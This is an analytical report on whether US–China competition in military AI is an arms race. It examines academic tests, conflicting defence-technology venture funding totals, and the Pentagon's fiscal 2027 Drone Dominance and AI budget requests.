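Economic growth could also explain China's figures without an arms race. China's military spending in 2025 was 1.7 per cent of national income, the same as its average from 2016 to 2024. A government that kept to a fixed share of a growing economy would produce much the same totals. China could still be reacting to the United States, because a government can keep military spending at the same share of national income while moving more of it to AI.

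US military spending may soon grow fast enough to pass Diehl's 8 per cent threshold, for reasons that have little to do with AI. A SIPRI statement published in Asia Pacific Defence Reporter predicted that the fall in US spending would be "short-lived", since Congress had already approved more than $1 trillion for 2026. Spending would jump if Congress granted close to the Pentagon's $1.5 trillion request for 2027, but only about 7 per cent of that request was for new technology and autonomy. If China's military spending also grew a little faster, a researcher applying Diehl's rule could report a joint build-up that consisted mostly of spending on ships, aircraft, munitions and pay.

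### Karaca's test of the AI arms race

Karaca (2026), in *The Military AI Competition Between the United States and China*, a master's thesis at Middle East Technical University in Ankara, applies the traditional idea of an arms race directly to AI. Karaca sets four conditions:

1. The two states disagree about the balance of power.
2. They have a "functional military relationship" (roughly, each one's forces matter to the other).
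3. A new technology is available that could lead to new weapons.
4. Both states' defence spending rises suddenly and keeps rising.

Karaca finds that the United States and China meet the first three conditions but not the fourth, and concludes that they are not in an AI arms race. SIPRI's latest figures support the finding about spending. China's spending has risen steadily for 31 years, which is continuous but not sudden, and US spending has just fallen.

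The conclusion about AI does not follow from it, because AI spending is too small to change the total much. Paul Scharre estimated that AI made up roughly 1 per cent of the US defence budget, which would be about $9.5 billion on SIPRI's figure for 2025. If the United States had doubled its AI spending in a year and changed nothing else, its total would have risen by about 1 per cent. The US total fell by about eight times that much in 2025, mostly because of a change in aid to Ukraine.

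An AI build-up would have to be extreme for total spending to meet Diehl's threshold. Suppose AI starts at 1 per cent of a budget and the rest of the budget does not grow. For the total to grow by 8 per cent in one year, AI spending would have to rise to nine times its original level. To sustain that growth for three years, AI spending would have to rise to 27 times its original level, and it would then take up more than a fifth of the budget.

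China's other military spending is growing, so AI would have to account for only part of an 8 per cent rise. Even so, if AI were 1 per cent of China's military budget and everything else grew by 5.5 per cent, AI spending would have to more than triple in a year for the total to grow by 8 per cent. SIPRI's figure for China is also an estimate, and a change of 1 per cent could easily be smaller than its margin of error.

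Karaca could reply that an arms race is by definition a large and costly build-up, so a contest over 1 per cent of the budget is not one. That is a reasonable use of the term, and it fits Wallace's requirement of abnormally fast growth in military spending. But Karaca's result would then show only that the United States and China are not in a general arms race. They could still be racing in AI, in the sense that each is spending more on it at least partly because the other is.

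Huntington's distinction between races over the quantity of arms and races over their quality gives another reason not to rely on spending totals. Two states competing over quality may replace old weapons with better ones without spending more overall. For example, if a rival is developing AI-piloted drones, an air force might respond by cancelling a crewed fighter and spending the money on its own drones, leaving its budget unchanged.

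### Rivalry, domestic politics or technology?

Shkurti Özdemir (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence 'Arms Dynamics'*, looks at motives instead of totals. The book, published by the Turkish policy institute SETA, takes its framework from the international relations scholar Barry Buzan. In Buzan's action-reaction model, a state arms because of threats from other states. In the domestic-structure model, it arms because of pressure from its own permanent military research programmes, arms manufacturers and politics. Shkurti Özdemir adds private technology companies to this model because of their role in developing AI.

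Buzan also proposed a technological imperative. Technology keeps advancing, much of it in the civilian economy, and states must keep modernising their forces or see them become obsolete. He treats this as the background to both of the other models, just as the absence of a world government is the background to international politics.

Shkurti Özdemir finds that foreign threats and domestic motives both contribute to the AI rivalry between the United States and China, but the technological imperative is the main driver. She concludes that the rivalry is an "arms competition" rather than an arms race, because the chance of war should be high in a race, and neither country is willing to start a direct war, at least in the short term.

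Her label for the rivalry depends on how she defines an arms race. Someone who defines one by why states arm, rather than by how likely they are to fight, could accept all her findings and still call the rivalry an arms race, because she finds that foreign threats are part of the cause. In her introduction, she describes the US-China competition as an example of an arms race. In her first chapter, she quotes the Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy, in which it warned that Chinese and Russian investments in military AI "threaten to erode our technological and operational advantages". That is at least a stated reaction to rivals' investment, although the investment was military and the strategy does not single out private money.

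It is also hard to separate the technological imperative from rivalry. According to a review in Insight Turkey, a journal that SETA also publishes, technology compels both countries to improve their forces "to avoid falling behind". But a country can only fall behind another country. If the Pentagon would buy the same AI systems whatever China did, technology is a common shock. If it buys them because China might get them first, the technology is why it reacts to China, and the technological and rivalry models describe the same decision.

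### What a better test would need

Neither study measures whether one country's military AI spending responds to the other's AI investment. To do that, a researcher would need several series of figures, each covering the same years:

- A's spending on military AI, in constant prices and with the same definition of AI throughout
- The military AI that B has demonstrated or put into service
- B's investment in AI, as foreign governments could have seen it at the time, with private and government money kept apart
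- The rest of A's military budget, to show whether AI is growing faster than everything else
- A's national income, and its spending on wars and other threats

With these, a researcher could add the missing term to Richardson's equation:

*A's AI spending this year* = *c* + *r* × *A's AI spending last year* + *k* × *B's demonstrated military AI* + *m* × *B's AI investment* + *other influences*

Here *c* is a constant and *r* measures how far A's spending carries on from the previous year. Pre-emptive pressure would mean that *m* is above zero after allowing for the weapons B has shown, which *k* captures. If *m* falls to zero once those weapons are in the equation, A is responding to real capabilities. For speculative pressure, private investment and company valuations would need an effect separate from that of B's government programmes. A positive *m* would still not prove that the investment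 caused the spending, because a technical breakthrough could have raised both.

American planners start work on a budget about two years before Congress approves it, so a researcher would also have to compare B's investment with A's plans at the time, not with A's payments in the same year. Otherwise an early reaction could look like a late one or none at all.

There are too few years of data to estimate the equation with any confidence. Ten years of annual budgets would give ten observations, and the equation has at least four unknown numbers before other influences are added. Karamanis and Kechrinioti had 61 years of data on Greece and Turkey and still needed strong starting assumptions.

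A may also respond to B's AI with something other than AI. Dunne and Smith point out that economists mostly study symmetric races, in which both sides build up the same kind of arms, because those are easier to estimate. Other races are asymmetric, and Smith mentions the historical contest between castle builders and makers of siege weapons. A country worried about AI-guided drones might buy jammers and interceptors, so a researcher would also need figures for defences against the rival's weapons.

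US budget documents list some AI programmes separately, so researchers have a partial spending series for the United States. They are unlikely to find a reliable public series for China's military AI, since SIPRI has to estimate even China's total military spending. Researchers could therefore use public budgets to test, at most, whether the United States responds to China, but an arms race requires each country to respond to the other.

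## What does venture funding for defence technology measure?

The closest public measure of private investment in military AI is defence-technology venture funding, which goes to young companies that sell military or dual-use products. Several data firms publish totals, and the largest for 2025 is about five times the smallest.

### Four totals for one year

*Defense tech startups had their best funding year ever in 2025* (Ruitenberg, 2026) reported two of the totals. PitchBook, which tracks private investment, counted $49.1 billion, while its competitor CB Insights counted $17.9 billion. Both totals include dual-use companies, but each firm sets its own criteria for which companies qualify.

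Harici's *Defense tech startups raise $12.3 billion as investors bet on next-generation warfare* reports that PitchBook also gave the Financial Times a much lower figure for 2025, $9.95 billion. Private Equity Wire's *VC defence tech investment surges to over $12bn* (2026), which covers the same report, does not define this narrower count, but the companies it names mostly make military drones, uncrewed boats or battlefield software. Tech Times' *Defense Tech Funding Smashes Records* (2026) gives the lowest total, $9.6 billion, from the database Crunchbase.

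| Count | Total for 2025 | What it includes | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| PitchBook, broad | $49.1 billion | Military and dual-use companies, including some whose main market is civilian | Ruitenberg |
| CB Insights | $17.9 billion | Military and dual-use companies, under its own classification | Ruitenberg |
| PitchBook, narrow | $9.95 billion | Apparently companies that sell mainly to armed forces | Harici |
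| Crunchbase | $9.6 billion | Military, national security and law enforcement start-ups | Tech Times |

PitchBook's *Vertical Snapshot* (Javaheri, 2025) divides its broad count of defence technology investment into 11 segments, including renewable energy, biotechnology and semiconductors. Investors put $54.8 billion into these segments in the year to June 2025, but only $564 million, about 1 per cent, went to the "defense-specific" segment, which covers missiles, hypersonic weapons and directed energy. That figure understates the money for weapons, because drones and uncrewed boats belong to a separate segment for autonomous systems, which received $10.5 billion. Even so, the two segments together received only about a fifth of the total.

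Some of the largest deals in the broad count have little obvious connection with defence. *Defense Tech VC Trends* (Javaheri, 2026) highlights a $1.5 billion round for Lambda, which supplies computing power for AI. It also counts Nvidia's deal of about $20 billion for the AI chip company Groq's technology among the year's defence "exits", the sales and stock market listings through which investors get their money back. PitchBook has a reason to count these companies, since an army may well need chips and computing power. But including them means that the total will rise when investors are enthusiastic about AI, regardless of their views on war.

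European figures have the same problem. The NATO Innovation Fund (2026), a venture fund backed by allied governments, reports that European companies in "defence, security and resilience" raised $8.7 billion in 2025. The data firm Dealroom puts funding for European defence start-ups alone at $2.6 billion. In a Chatham House paper, Bego writes in consecutive sentences that American and European defence start-ups raised $7.7 billion between January and October 2025, and that private defence investment for the year exceeded $48 billion.

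The totals also change after publication. In August 2025 PitchBook put funding for 2024 at $37.9 billion, but by January 2026 it had cut that figure to $27.2 billion, presumably because it had changed which companies or deals it counted. Funding in 2025 was 81 per cent higher than the revised 2024 figure, but only 30 per cent higher than the earlier one. Anyone who takes the figures for the two years from different reports could therefore miss most of the growth.

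### How much funding grew in 2026

Comparisons between years are reliable only within a single series, and preferably within a single edition of it. PitchBook's broad count reached a record in the third quarter of 2026, when investors put $37.9 billion into 269 deals, an increase of 117.5 per cent on the previous quarter (Garfinkle, 2026, *Defense tech VC hit a record $37.9 billion last quarter*).

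The number of deals hardly rose. In July, *Defense tech could be entering its awkward teenage years* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported 262 deals worth $19.8 billion in the first quarter. The average deal grew from about $76 million in the first quarter to $141 million in the third, which suggests that a few very large rounds produced most of the increase.

Growth since 2025 is harder to establish. PitchBook's February report gave $11.3 billion for the third quarter of 2025, so funding appears to have more than tripled in a year. But Garfinkle cites PitchBook for a figure of about $17 billion in the first quarter of 2025, while PitchBook's own August 2025 report gave $9.3 billion. If PitchBook has since revised its 2025 figures upwards, funding has grown less than it seems.

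Dealroom counted $7.4 billion of venture funding for European defence technology in 2026 up to 20 September. Tech.eu's *European defencetech hits record $7.4B as investment nearly triples in 2026* (2026) puts this at 11.1 per cent of all European venture capital. The near-tripling in the headline fits a comparison of less than nine months of 2026 with the whole of 2025. At about the same point in 2025, the previous edition of the series had counted only $1.5 billion, according to Resilience Media's *European defence tech funding surges* (2025). Compared with that figure, the increase would be almost fivefold, though probably a little less because Dealroom tends to raise its figures later. For example, it raised its total for 2024 from $1 billion to $1.2 billion.

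A few companies account for much of the money. Nexithon Technologies' *Europe’s $10.5B defence tech boom and the exit gap underneath it* (2026), an investor's blog post based largely on Dealroom's data, describes two rounds that closed 11 days apart in July. Helsing, which develops military AI, raised $1.8 billion, and the drone maker Quantum Systems raised $1.2 billion. Together, the two Munich companies raised about 40 per cent of the European total. In the United States, the weapons maker Anduril raised $5 billion in May, about a third of the worldwide total Crunchbase counted for the first five months of the year.

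Nexithon Technologies also says that seven rounds made up more than 85 per cent of defence funding across NATO and allied countries. This seems too high. The post's other figures imply a total of about $26 billion, 85 per cent of which is $22 billion. Anduril, Helsing and Quantum Systems raised $8 billion between them, so the other four companies would have needed to raise $14 billion.

Because a few companies raise so much of the money, a quarterly total mostly reflects when they raise it. The effect is strongest in counts that define the sector narrowly. Anduril's $2.5 billion round in June 2025 made up about a quarter of Crunchbase's total for the year but only a twentieth of PitchBook's broader one. If Anduril had waited until January 2026, Crunchbase would have reported much slower growth for 2025, even with no change in Anduril's weapons.

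American investors provided 47 per cent of European defence-technology funding in 2026, up from 12 per cent in 2020. A researcher therefore has to decide whether an American investment in the German company Helsing counts as American or German. The company's location probably matters more to a rival government worried about weapons, because it affects which armies will get the product and who can control its export. A researcher asking whether cheap American capital is driving the boom would need to record the investor's location.

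### Speculation or demand?

Venture funding for defence technology grew much faster than venture funding as a whole in 2025. By CB Insights' count, defence funding rose 145 per cent, from $7.3 billion to $17.9 billion, while funding for companies of every kind rose 47 per cent. If defence funding had also grown by 47 per cent, it would have reached about $10.7 billion, so the general boom can account for only about a third of the increase.

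The difference seems to have widened in 2026. *Rocket fuel* (Bishop, 2026) reports that venture funding in the United States fell by 40 per cent in the third quarter, when PitchBook's worldwide total for defence more than doubled. *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (Financial News, 2026) gives the accounting firm KPMG's total for all venture funding. If KPMG and PitchBook count deals in the same way, defence technology received about 22 per cent of that total. PitchBook had put the share at 7.9 per cent in the year to June 2025. Investors are unlikely to have moved so much money into weapons alone, and some of the increase may come from AI companies that PitchBook classes as defence.

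Valuations are better evidence of speculation than fast growth in funding, which a real increase in demand would also cause. Early-stage defence start-ups have sold shares at prices that value the companies at 17 to 50 times their annual revenue. At 50 times revenue, a start-up with annual sales of $10 million is valued at $500 million. If mature defence companies are worth about five times their revenue, the start-up's sales must grow tenfold to justify that valuation. At 17 times revenue, they must more than triple.

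Several people who have profited from the boom think valuations are too high. Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, said in June that there was "a bit of a bubble" and warned that raising capital at high valuations creates expectations a company may not meet. Trae Stephens, one of its founders, called the multiples of mid-stage start-ups "completely disconnected from reality". Neither man is neutral, since Anduril competes with these start-ups for staff and contracts. But they also have something to lose if investors lose confidence, because Anduril's own valuation doubled in less than a year, to $61 billion.

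Aidan Madigan-Curtis, a partner at the venture firm Eclipse, told Garfinkle that "tourist investors" may care most about who invested in the previous round. If so, a start-up's third funding round may add little information to the first, which makes it easier for foreign analysts to count the same evidence twice.

One view is that venture investors are responding to demand for weapons that armies have already used. Jason Saltzman of CB Insights told Ruitenberg that the war in Ukraine had shown in combat that drones and autonomous systems work, and that this changed how venture investors saw defence. Governments have also raised their defence budgets, and defenders of the boom expect demand for autonomous systems and surveillance to outlast the current wars.

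The mix of companies funded partly supports this. By Javaheri's count, about 87 per cent of funding in 2025 went to late-stage and "venture growth" companies, and only $1.1 billion of the $49.9 billion total went to the youngest. The report calls the boom an "industrialization cycle", meaning investors are now paying for production more than invention. A late-stage company can still be developing an unproven weapon, as Shield AI is with the X-BAT. But if most of the money pays for factories and products already on sale, less of it should give rivals reason to fear weapons that do not yet exist.

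Whether the valuations are reasonable depends on how much governments buy. Pipeline Road (2026), a marketing agency, summarises an analysis that valued venture-backed defence companies at about $130 billion at the end of 2025, excluding SpaceX and adjusting for civilian sales. To justify that valuation, the companies would need annual revenue of $25 billion to $30 billion, or about 3 per cent of the roughly $1 trillion that the United States, NATO members and other allies spend on buying, developing and operating military equipment. That seems possible, but the revenue needed has since risen, because Anduril's new valuation alone added about $30 billion to the total.

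FW.MEDIA's *DEFENSE* (2026) argues that investors are funding European start-ups such as Helsing and Quantum Systems on the assumption that they will sell across the continent, while armies still order according to national procedures and industrial interests. Overall demand is not in doubt, since EU countries bought €115 billion of military equipment in 2025. But governments could spend everything they have promised and still leave some of these companies without enough customers.

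Speculation and demand are difficult to separate. An investor who values a company at 50 times its revenue may believe that its weapon will work, that the Pentagon will buy the weapon whether or not it works well, or that another investor will soon pay more for the company. A rival can learn something about the weapon only from the first belief.

### Does private money lead or follow?

Venture funding for defence technology fell in 2022 and 2023, when a quick response by investors to the war in Ukraine should have raised it. In the series Javaheri published in 2025, the broad count peaked at $50.9 billion in 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion, then dropped to $34.1 billion in 2022 and $28.1 billion in 2023. Crunchbase's much narrower count was $3.9 billion in 2021 and did not exceed that until 2025. In those years, defence funding followed overall venture funding more closely than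 it followed the war.

Investors may have needed time to react, because a venture firm normally raises a fund first and then spends several years choosing companies. Javaheri and Waldock (2026), in *Who's Funding Defense Tech?*, identified 140 funds involved in defence technology. These raised $592 million in 2019 and $7.1 billion in 2023, before the surge in deals. Such a delay would fit the idea that the war attracted the money. But the same funds raised $1.5 billion in 2024, and the $25.8 billion they raised over seven years is about half of what PitchBook counted in deals in 2025 alone. Much of the money for the surge must have come from other investors.

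Governments have also encouraged the investment. The Washington Times (2026) reports that investment accelerated sharply after the Trump administration took office, partly because the Pentagon and other officials publicly called for more venture capital. In March 2026 the US Army gave Anduril a ten-year contract with a ceiling of $20 billion, and two months later the company raised $5 billion. Here private money seems to have followed public money, or at least the promise of it. But investors had already valued Anduril at $30.5 billion in June 2025, so they were also betting on orders the government had not yet placed.

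Public and private money can be hard to tell apart in venture funding. In-Q-Tel, an investment firm funded by American intelligence agencies, has backed nearly 480 companies, and the NATO Innovation Fund also invests public money in start-ups. Governments can also support private funds with loans. When a public investor joins a funding round, venture totals may include the whole round, so some of the same money can appear in both those totals and government spending figures.

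To establish whether investment or government demand usually comes first, a researcher could list the dates of each company's funding rounds, test results, contracts and mentions in budget plans. Yearly totals cannot show this order, because a contract in March and a funding round in May fall in the same year. If rounds tended to follow contracts, most investors would be reacting to governments. If rounds tended to come first, investors might have created the demand by funding something that officials then wanted, or they might have known what officials were planning. Interviews or internal documents could help distinguish these two explanations.

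### Missing money

Companies sometimes announce a round late or not at all. In August 2025 PitchBook counted 165 deals worth $19.1 billion for the second quarter of that year. By February 2026 its count for the same quarter had risen to 253, but the total value had fallen to $18.3 billion, probably because PitchBook had found many small deals and removed or corrected some large ones. Figures for the latest quarter are therefore the least reliable, although they usually get the most attention. Secret rounds present a different problem, since a foreign government can react to them only if its intelligence services find out.

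The totals also omit what large companies spend on their own projects. Bego cites an estimate that the largest American technology companies invested more than $300 billion in data centres and other infrastructure in 2025, about six times PitchBook's broad total for defence deals. Most of this is for commercial AI, but some of the same companies sell to the Pentagon. Established arms manufacturers also develop autonomous weapons, and venture databases don't record work they fund from their own revenue.

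The largest gap in these data is China. American and European companies account for $16.7 billion of CB Insights' $17.9 billion for 2025, leaving $1.2 billion for the rest of the world. Dealroom's comparisons cover NATO and its allies, so they exclude China. Much Chinese investment in strategic technology comes through state-guided funds, which invest public and private money in industries the government has chosen. None of these totals shows how much those funds put into military AI. A low figure for Chinese defence start-ups may therefore reflect how China funds technology rather than how much it spends.

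Public budgets might allow one test, which is whether the United States reacts to Chinese investment. The gap also weakens this test, because venture databases mostly lack figures for that investment.

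## What do government AI budgets show?

The United States publishes unusually detailed figures for military AI, and its largest request so far is for fiscal 2027. The fullest account of that request is the *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), released in April by the comptroller of the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War. The overview covers only the $350 billion that the Pentagon wanted through the one-off reconciliation bill.

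Of that sum, $102.5 billion was for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy". The Pentagon wanted $53.6 billion for a programme called Drone Dominance, $46.0 billion for AI infrastructure, $2.4 billion for a classified programme called AI-Enabled Deterrence, and $0.5 billion for projects that would use AI in cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance.

### How much of the request is for AI?

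The Pentagon requested $1.45 trillion in total. The $1.5 trillion in most news reports also includes defence work in other departments, such as nuclear weapons programmes at the Department of Energy. The three programmes with AI in their names come to $48.9 billion, or 3.4 per cent of the Pentagon's request. Including Drone Dominance raises the share to 7.1 per cent.

Neither percentage is a good measure of spending on AI weapons. Most of the narrower figure is for computing centres and portable computing equipment, which could be used for targeting or for payroll. The Pentagon justified this spending largely as a way to save money, because its offices buy AI chips separately and end up with disconnected clusters. But the narrower figure leaves out the $4.5 billion the Pentagon wanted for software that would let drones work together. Including it would raise the share to 3.7 per cent. Both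 percentages also omit any AI in the regular budget, such as the software in a new aircraft.

A search of the budget tables for "artificial intelligence" would give a much lower figure. At the back of the overview, the Department of War lists the account line that would hold each sum. Only one line has AI in its title, and it holds $4.2 billion, or 0.3 per cent of the total request. Another $29.5 billion of the infrastructure money is in a line called "Major Equipment, OSD" (Office of the Secretary of Defense). The classified programme is under "Multi-Domain Joint Operations". AI therefore makes up between 0.3 and 7.1 per cent of the request, depending on the definition.

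Drone Dominance has five parts:

| Part | Request | Share | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset purchases and industrial signal | $16.9 billion | 31% | Buying drones for use in the air, on land and at sea |
| Defence against drones | $14.4 billion | 27% | Interceptors and other protection for more than 250 sites |
| Contested logistics | $13.5 billion | 25% | Leased sites, container platforms and transport to keep drones supplied under attack |
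| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5 billion | 8% | Software that lets drones work together |
| Force generation | $4.3 billion | 8% | Personnel, training and exercises |

More than half of the money is for logistics and defence against drones, and less than a third is for buying drones. Drones that could threaten those 250 sites are already in use, so the defensive spending looks more like a response to an existing threat than preparation for a future one. Officials gave a similar reason for the rest of the spending. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*, the Pentagon cited lessons from recent conflicts, and Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present the budget, cited Ukraine.

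The Pentagon mentions rivals only briefly in its description of this spending. It wrote that the $0.5 billion of AI projects would demonstrate the pace it needs "to stay ahead of our adversaries", but did not name a country, a company or an investment. This is weak evidence either way, because budget books rarely discuss foreign companies and further details of both Drone Dominance and AI-Enabled Deterrence are classified.

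### An office that grew 242-fold on paper

All $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance would go through the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office set up in 2025 that took over the Replicator drone programme. The office tests companies' systems and works on connecting them. The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for it in fiscal 2027, up from $225.9 million in 2026, but only $1 billion of the request was in the regular budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*.

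That percentage measures the growth of one office's budget, which is much faster than the growth of drone spending. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon had already requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems across its programmes in fiscal 2026. The new figure of $53.6 billion is four times that, but it includes logistics and defences that the earlier one may not have covered.

The $53.6 billion also covers more than one year. The Pentagon described it as a "multi-year investment", and Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, said the department used reconciliation partly because it gave more choice about when to commit the money. Spread evenly over four years, it would come to $13.4 billion a year, the same as the 2026 request for autonomous systems. The armed services have their own drone programmes, so total spending would still rise, but by much less than if the $53.6 billion were all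 spent in one year.

The title of the account that holds the money is misleading too. Hurst told reporters that the money for drones and counter-drone systems was "all going into existing systems and technologies", although the account is called "Advanced Component Development and Prototypes", where a researcher might expect to find weapons that do not exist yet. Whitney explained that the office uses research money because drones now change within weeks, and it does not expect to buy one fixed design in large numbers. The same account could therefore pay for an untested idea or for a small batch of drones that already work.

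The office's figures may soon become harder to compare. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the military's scattered drone work under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. Moving existing programmes to the new command would make its budget grow rapidly even if the Pentagon bought no additional drones.

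### One request for $50 billion, or two?

In October 2026 Hegseth said the Pentagon wanted roughly $50 billion in reconciliation money for autonomous and robotic systems. In *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Federal Times, 2026), Oliverio describes this as separate from the $53.6 billion in the 2027 budget request, which would mean the Pentagon was seeking more than $100 billion for drones.

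Hegseth's $50 billion was almost certainly the same money as the $53.6 billion in the comptroller's tables, probably rounded down. The tables put all $53.6 billion inside the $350 billion reconciliation request, and no other part of that request has anything close to $50 billion for autonomous systems. A second request of that size would have raised the reconciliation total to about $400 billion, but in November Hegseth was still asking for "$350 billion at a minimum" (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*).

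Oliverio also correctly cautions that the reconciliation money might not all be for buying drones. Only $16.9 billion of the $53.6 billion is in the line for purchases.

### What Congress has done

By the start of December 2026, Congress had not approved any of the $102.5 billion. The House had passed its plan for $60 billion in reconciliation money by only two votes, and the Senate did not vote on a plan before the November elections (Mesa, 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*). President Trump then urged Senate Republicans to pass the full $350 billion before Democrats take control of Congress in January. On 18 November, Senate majority leader John Thune called it an "open question" whether Republicans had the votes (CBS News, *Thune says it's still an "open question"*).

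If Congress granted $60 billion and divided it in the same proportions as the request, Drone Dominance would get about $9 billion and the three AI programmes about $8 billion. Congress could divide it differently.

The regular spending bills contain much smaller sums. *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27* (Insinna, 2026) reports that in June the House Appropriations Committee proposed $1 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the same as the Pentagon's regular request, and $1.4 billion for a task force on defence against drones. In November, Republicans on the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed an additional $3 billion for the group and $2 billion for the task force, and spread the money across the armed services.

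The senators were much readier to pay for familiar weapons that were running short than for the drone programme. The Pentagon had wanted $43.4 billion of reconciliation money to start multiyear contracts for missiles and interceptors, and the Senate bill includes $40.6 billion of regular funding for new contracts of this kind. The extra $3 billion for the drone group is less than 6 per cent of the $54.6 billion the Pentagon wanted for Drone Dominance. This choice fits ordinary defence spending better than alarm about a future weapon, although the senators may also have doubted that a small office could spend so much money well.

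Money for new programmes may be months away. Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Senate Appropriations Committee, expected another stopgap law lasting until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The committee notes that such laws extend regular funding but not programmes paid for through reconciliation.

The Pentagon's drone request is weaker evidence of alarm than a smaller sum taken from other programmes would have been. Within a fixed budget, more money for drones means less for ships or aircraft. The Pentagon avoided that choice for all but $1 billion of the group's funding by asking for extra money in a separate bill.

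In June, however, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that if the reconciliation bill failed, the Pentagon would consider how many expensive traditional weapons to "sacrifice in place of low-cost autonomous weapons" (Freedberg 2026, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). Michael was trying to persuade Congress to pass the bill, so this may have been partly a bargaining position. Cutting traditional weapons in favor of autonomous ones in the 2028 budget request would be good evidence that the Pentagon gives autonomous weapons priority, but it would not show whether the reason was China, Ukraine or cost.

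### Public money meant to attract private money

The largest part of Drone Dominance is called "Asset Purchases and Industrial Signal". The Pentagon wants both to buy drones and to get manufacturers to invest in production by showing them that it will be a large customer. It did not say how much of the $16.9 billion was for drones it needs immediately and how much was meant to encourage companies to expand.

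If this works, government demand will increase private investment. If drone companies raised more money in 2027 and received larger Pentagon orders in 2028, private investment would seem to have come first, but investors might have been responding to a budget line published in April 2026.

A signal is useful to a company only if the company expects the orders to continue. Someone who builds a drone factory needs customers for years, but Hegseth described the drone money as a one-time investment. The Senate Appropriations Committee argues that moving long-term programmes into one-time funding weakens the stable signals that encourage private investment. It adds that almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation money, the Pentagon had committed only half of it. The committee's main example is munitions, but its argument applies at least as well to drones, because a drone company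 may have no earlier orders to rely on.

The Pentagon also lends money to companies. Its Office of Strategic Capital, which the Department of War calls its "internal investment bank", makes loans for projects it considers important to national defence, including supply chains and new technologies. One of the office's stated aims is to "crowd in private capital", which means using public loans to encourage private investors to add their own money. The Pentagon requested $20 billion for the office through reconciliation and another $216 million in the regular budget. Breaking Defense puts the office's fiscal 2026 funding at $1.5 billion.

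The $20 billion would cover what the government expects the office's loans to cost it, mainly because some borrowers fail to repay. A US agency's budget has to cover only this expected cost, called a credit subsidy, rather than the full amount lent. Congress has already authorised the office to lend up to $200 billion in total. If $20 billion supported all of that lending, the government would expect to lose about 10 cents on each dollar. Comparing the $20 billion with a weapons purchase would therefore understate how much money could reach companies, while comparing the full $200 billion would ignore that borrowers are supposed to repay it.

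None of this is part of the $102.5 billion for technology and autonomy, because the Pentagon classes it as support for industry. The loans could also go to a mine or a battery factory, so they do not belong in a total for AI. The same is true of a proposed National Security Investment Fund, for which the Pentagon wanted $1 billion. The fund would invest in technologies that take a long time to develop, including AI hardware and quantum computing, and reinvest its returns. In these cases the Pentagon would be backing products before they were ready, much as a venture investor does.

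Such programmes make venture totals harder to interpret. Suppose a drone company borrows $100 million from the Office of Strategic Capital and then raises $300 million from private investors, who feel safer because the government is involved. A venture database would record the $300 million as private investment, but some of those investors might have stayed away without the loan. A foreign government that treated the round as independent evidence about the company's technology would give it too much weight.

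### Earlier American figures

The Pentagon has published figures for AI or autonomy in most years since its 2020 request, but it has changed what it counts. The table gives requests, not the sums that Congress approved.

| Fiscal year | AI | Autonomy and drones | Change of definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.9 billion | $3.7 billion | Unmanned and autonomous systems counted together |
| 2021 | $0.8 billion | $1.7 billion | Autonomy only, apparently a narrower category |
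| 2022 | $0.9 billion | No comparable figure | None announced for AI |
| 2024 | $1.8 billion | No comparable figure | None announced, but the scope may have grown |
| 2025 | $1.8 billion | No comparable figure | None announced |
| 2026 | No comparable figure | $13.4 billion | A new category for autonomous systems, with a further $3.1 billion for defence against drones |
| 2027 | $48.9 billion | $53.6 billion | AI now includes large computing centres; drones now include logistics and defence against drones |

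The 2027 request for AI is $2.9 billion excluding infrastructure, about 60 per cent more than in 2025. Including the $46.0 billion for infrastructure makes the increase 27-fold. Neither comparison is exact, because the 2027 figure covers only reconciliation money, while the figures for earlier years covered AI projects in the regular budget.

Defence against drones is probably the easiest category to compare across the last two years. The US request rose from $3.1 billion in 2026 to at least $14.4 billion in 2027. DefenseScoop reports that officials described a further $21 billion for munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced systems such as drones that fly alongside crewed fighters, but did not say how much was for defence against drones. The clearest growth in requested American spending is therefore in protection against a weapon that several armies already use.

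Outside estimates can differ widely from official ones for the same year. Paul Scharre cited $5 billion for AI in fiscal 2020, more than five times the Pentagon's own figure. Both could be accurate, because an outside analyst may count AI inside larger programmes while the Pentagon names only its main AI projects.

To build a consistent series, a researcher would have to choose a definition of AI spending and apply it to each programme in every year's budget books. They could keep separate totals for AI software, computing infrastructure, uncrewed vehicles and defences against drones. If the software total grew faster than the others, it would be more plausible that the spending was a reaction to a rival's AI. The Pentagon's published categories do not allow this comparison before 2027, and all four totals would omit classified programmes.

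### What other governments publish

Britain has set a target for spending on new technology but does not publish a regular total for military AI. In 2025 its government promised to spend at least 10 per cent of the defence equipment budget on "novel technologies", which include drones and AI, and set aside £400 million for a new organisation, UK Defence Innovation. Because the target is a share of the budget, spending on new technology will rise with the equipment budget, without any new decision about AI. Officials could also move closer to the target by reclassifying existing programmes as novel.

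The European Union has little defence money of its own because its member states pay for their armed forces. Its main programme for military research, the European Defence Fund, began with just under €8 billion for 2021 to 2027. Its founding law reserves 4 to 8 per cent of this for "disruptive technologies", or about €320 million to €640 million. Some AI projects qualify, but so do other technologies, and the fund also pays for AI within ordinary projects such as aircraft and command systems. To calculate a European total, a researcher would need to examine 27 national budgets, each with its own definitions.

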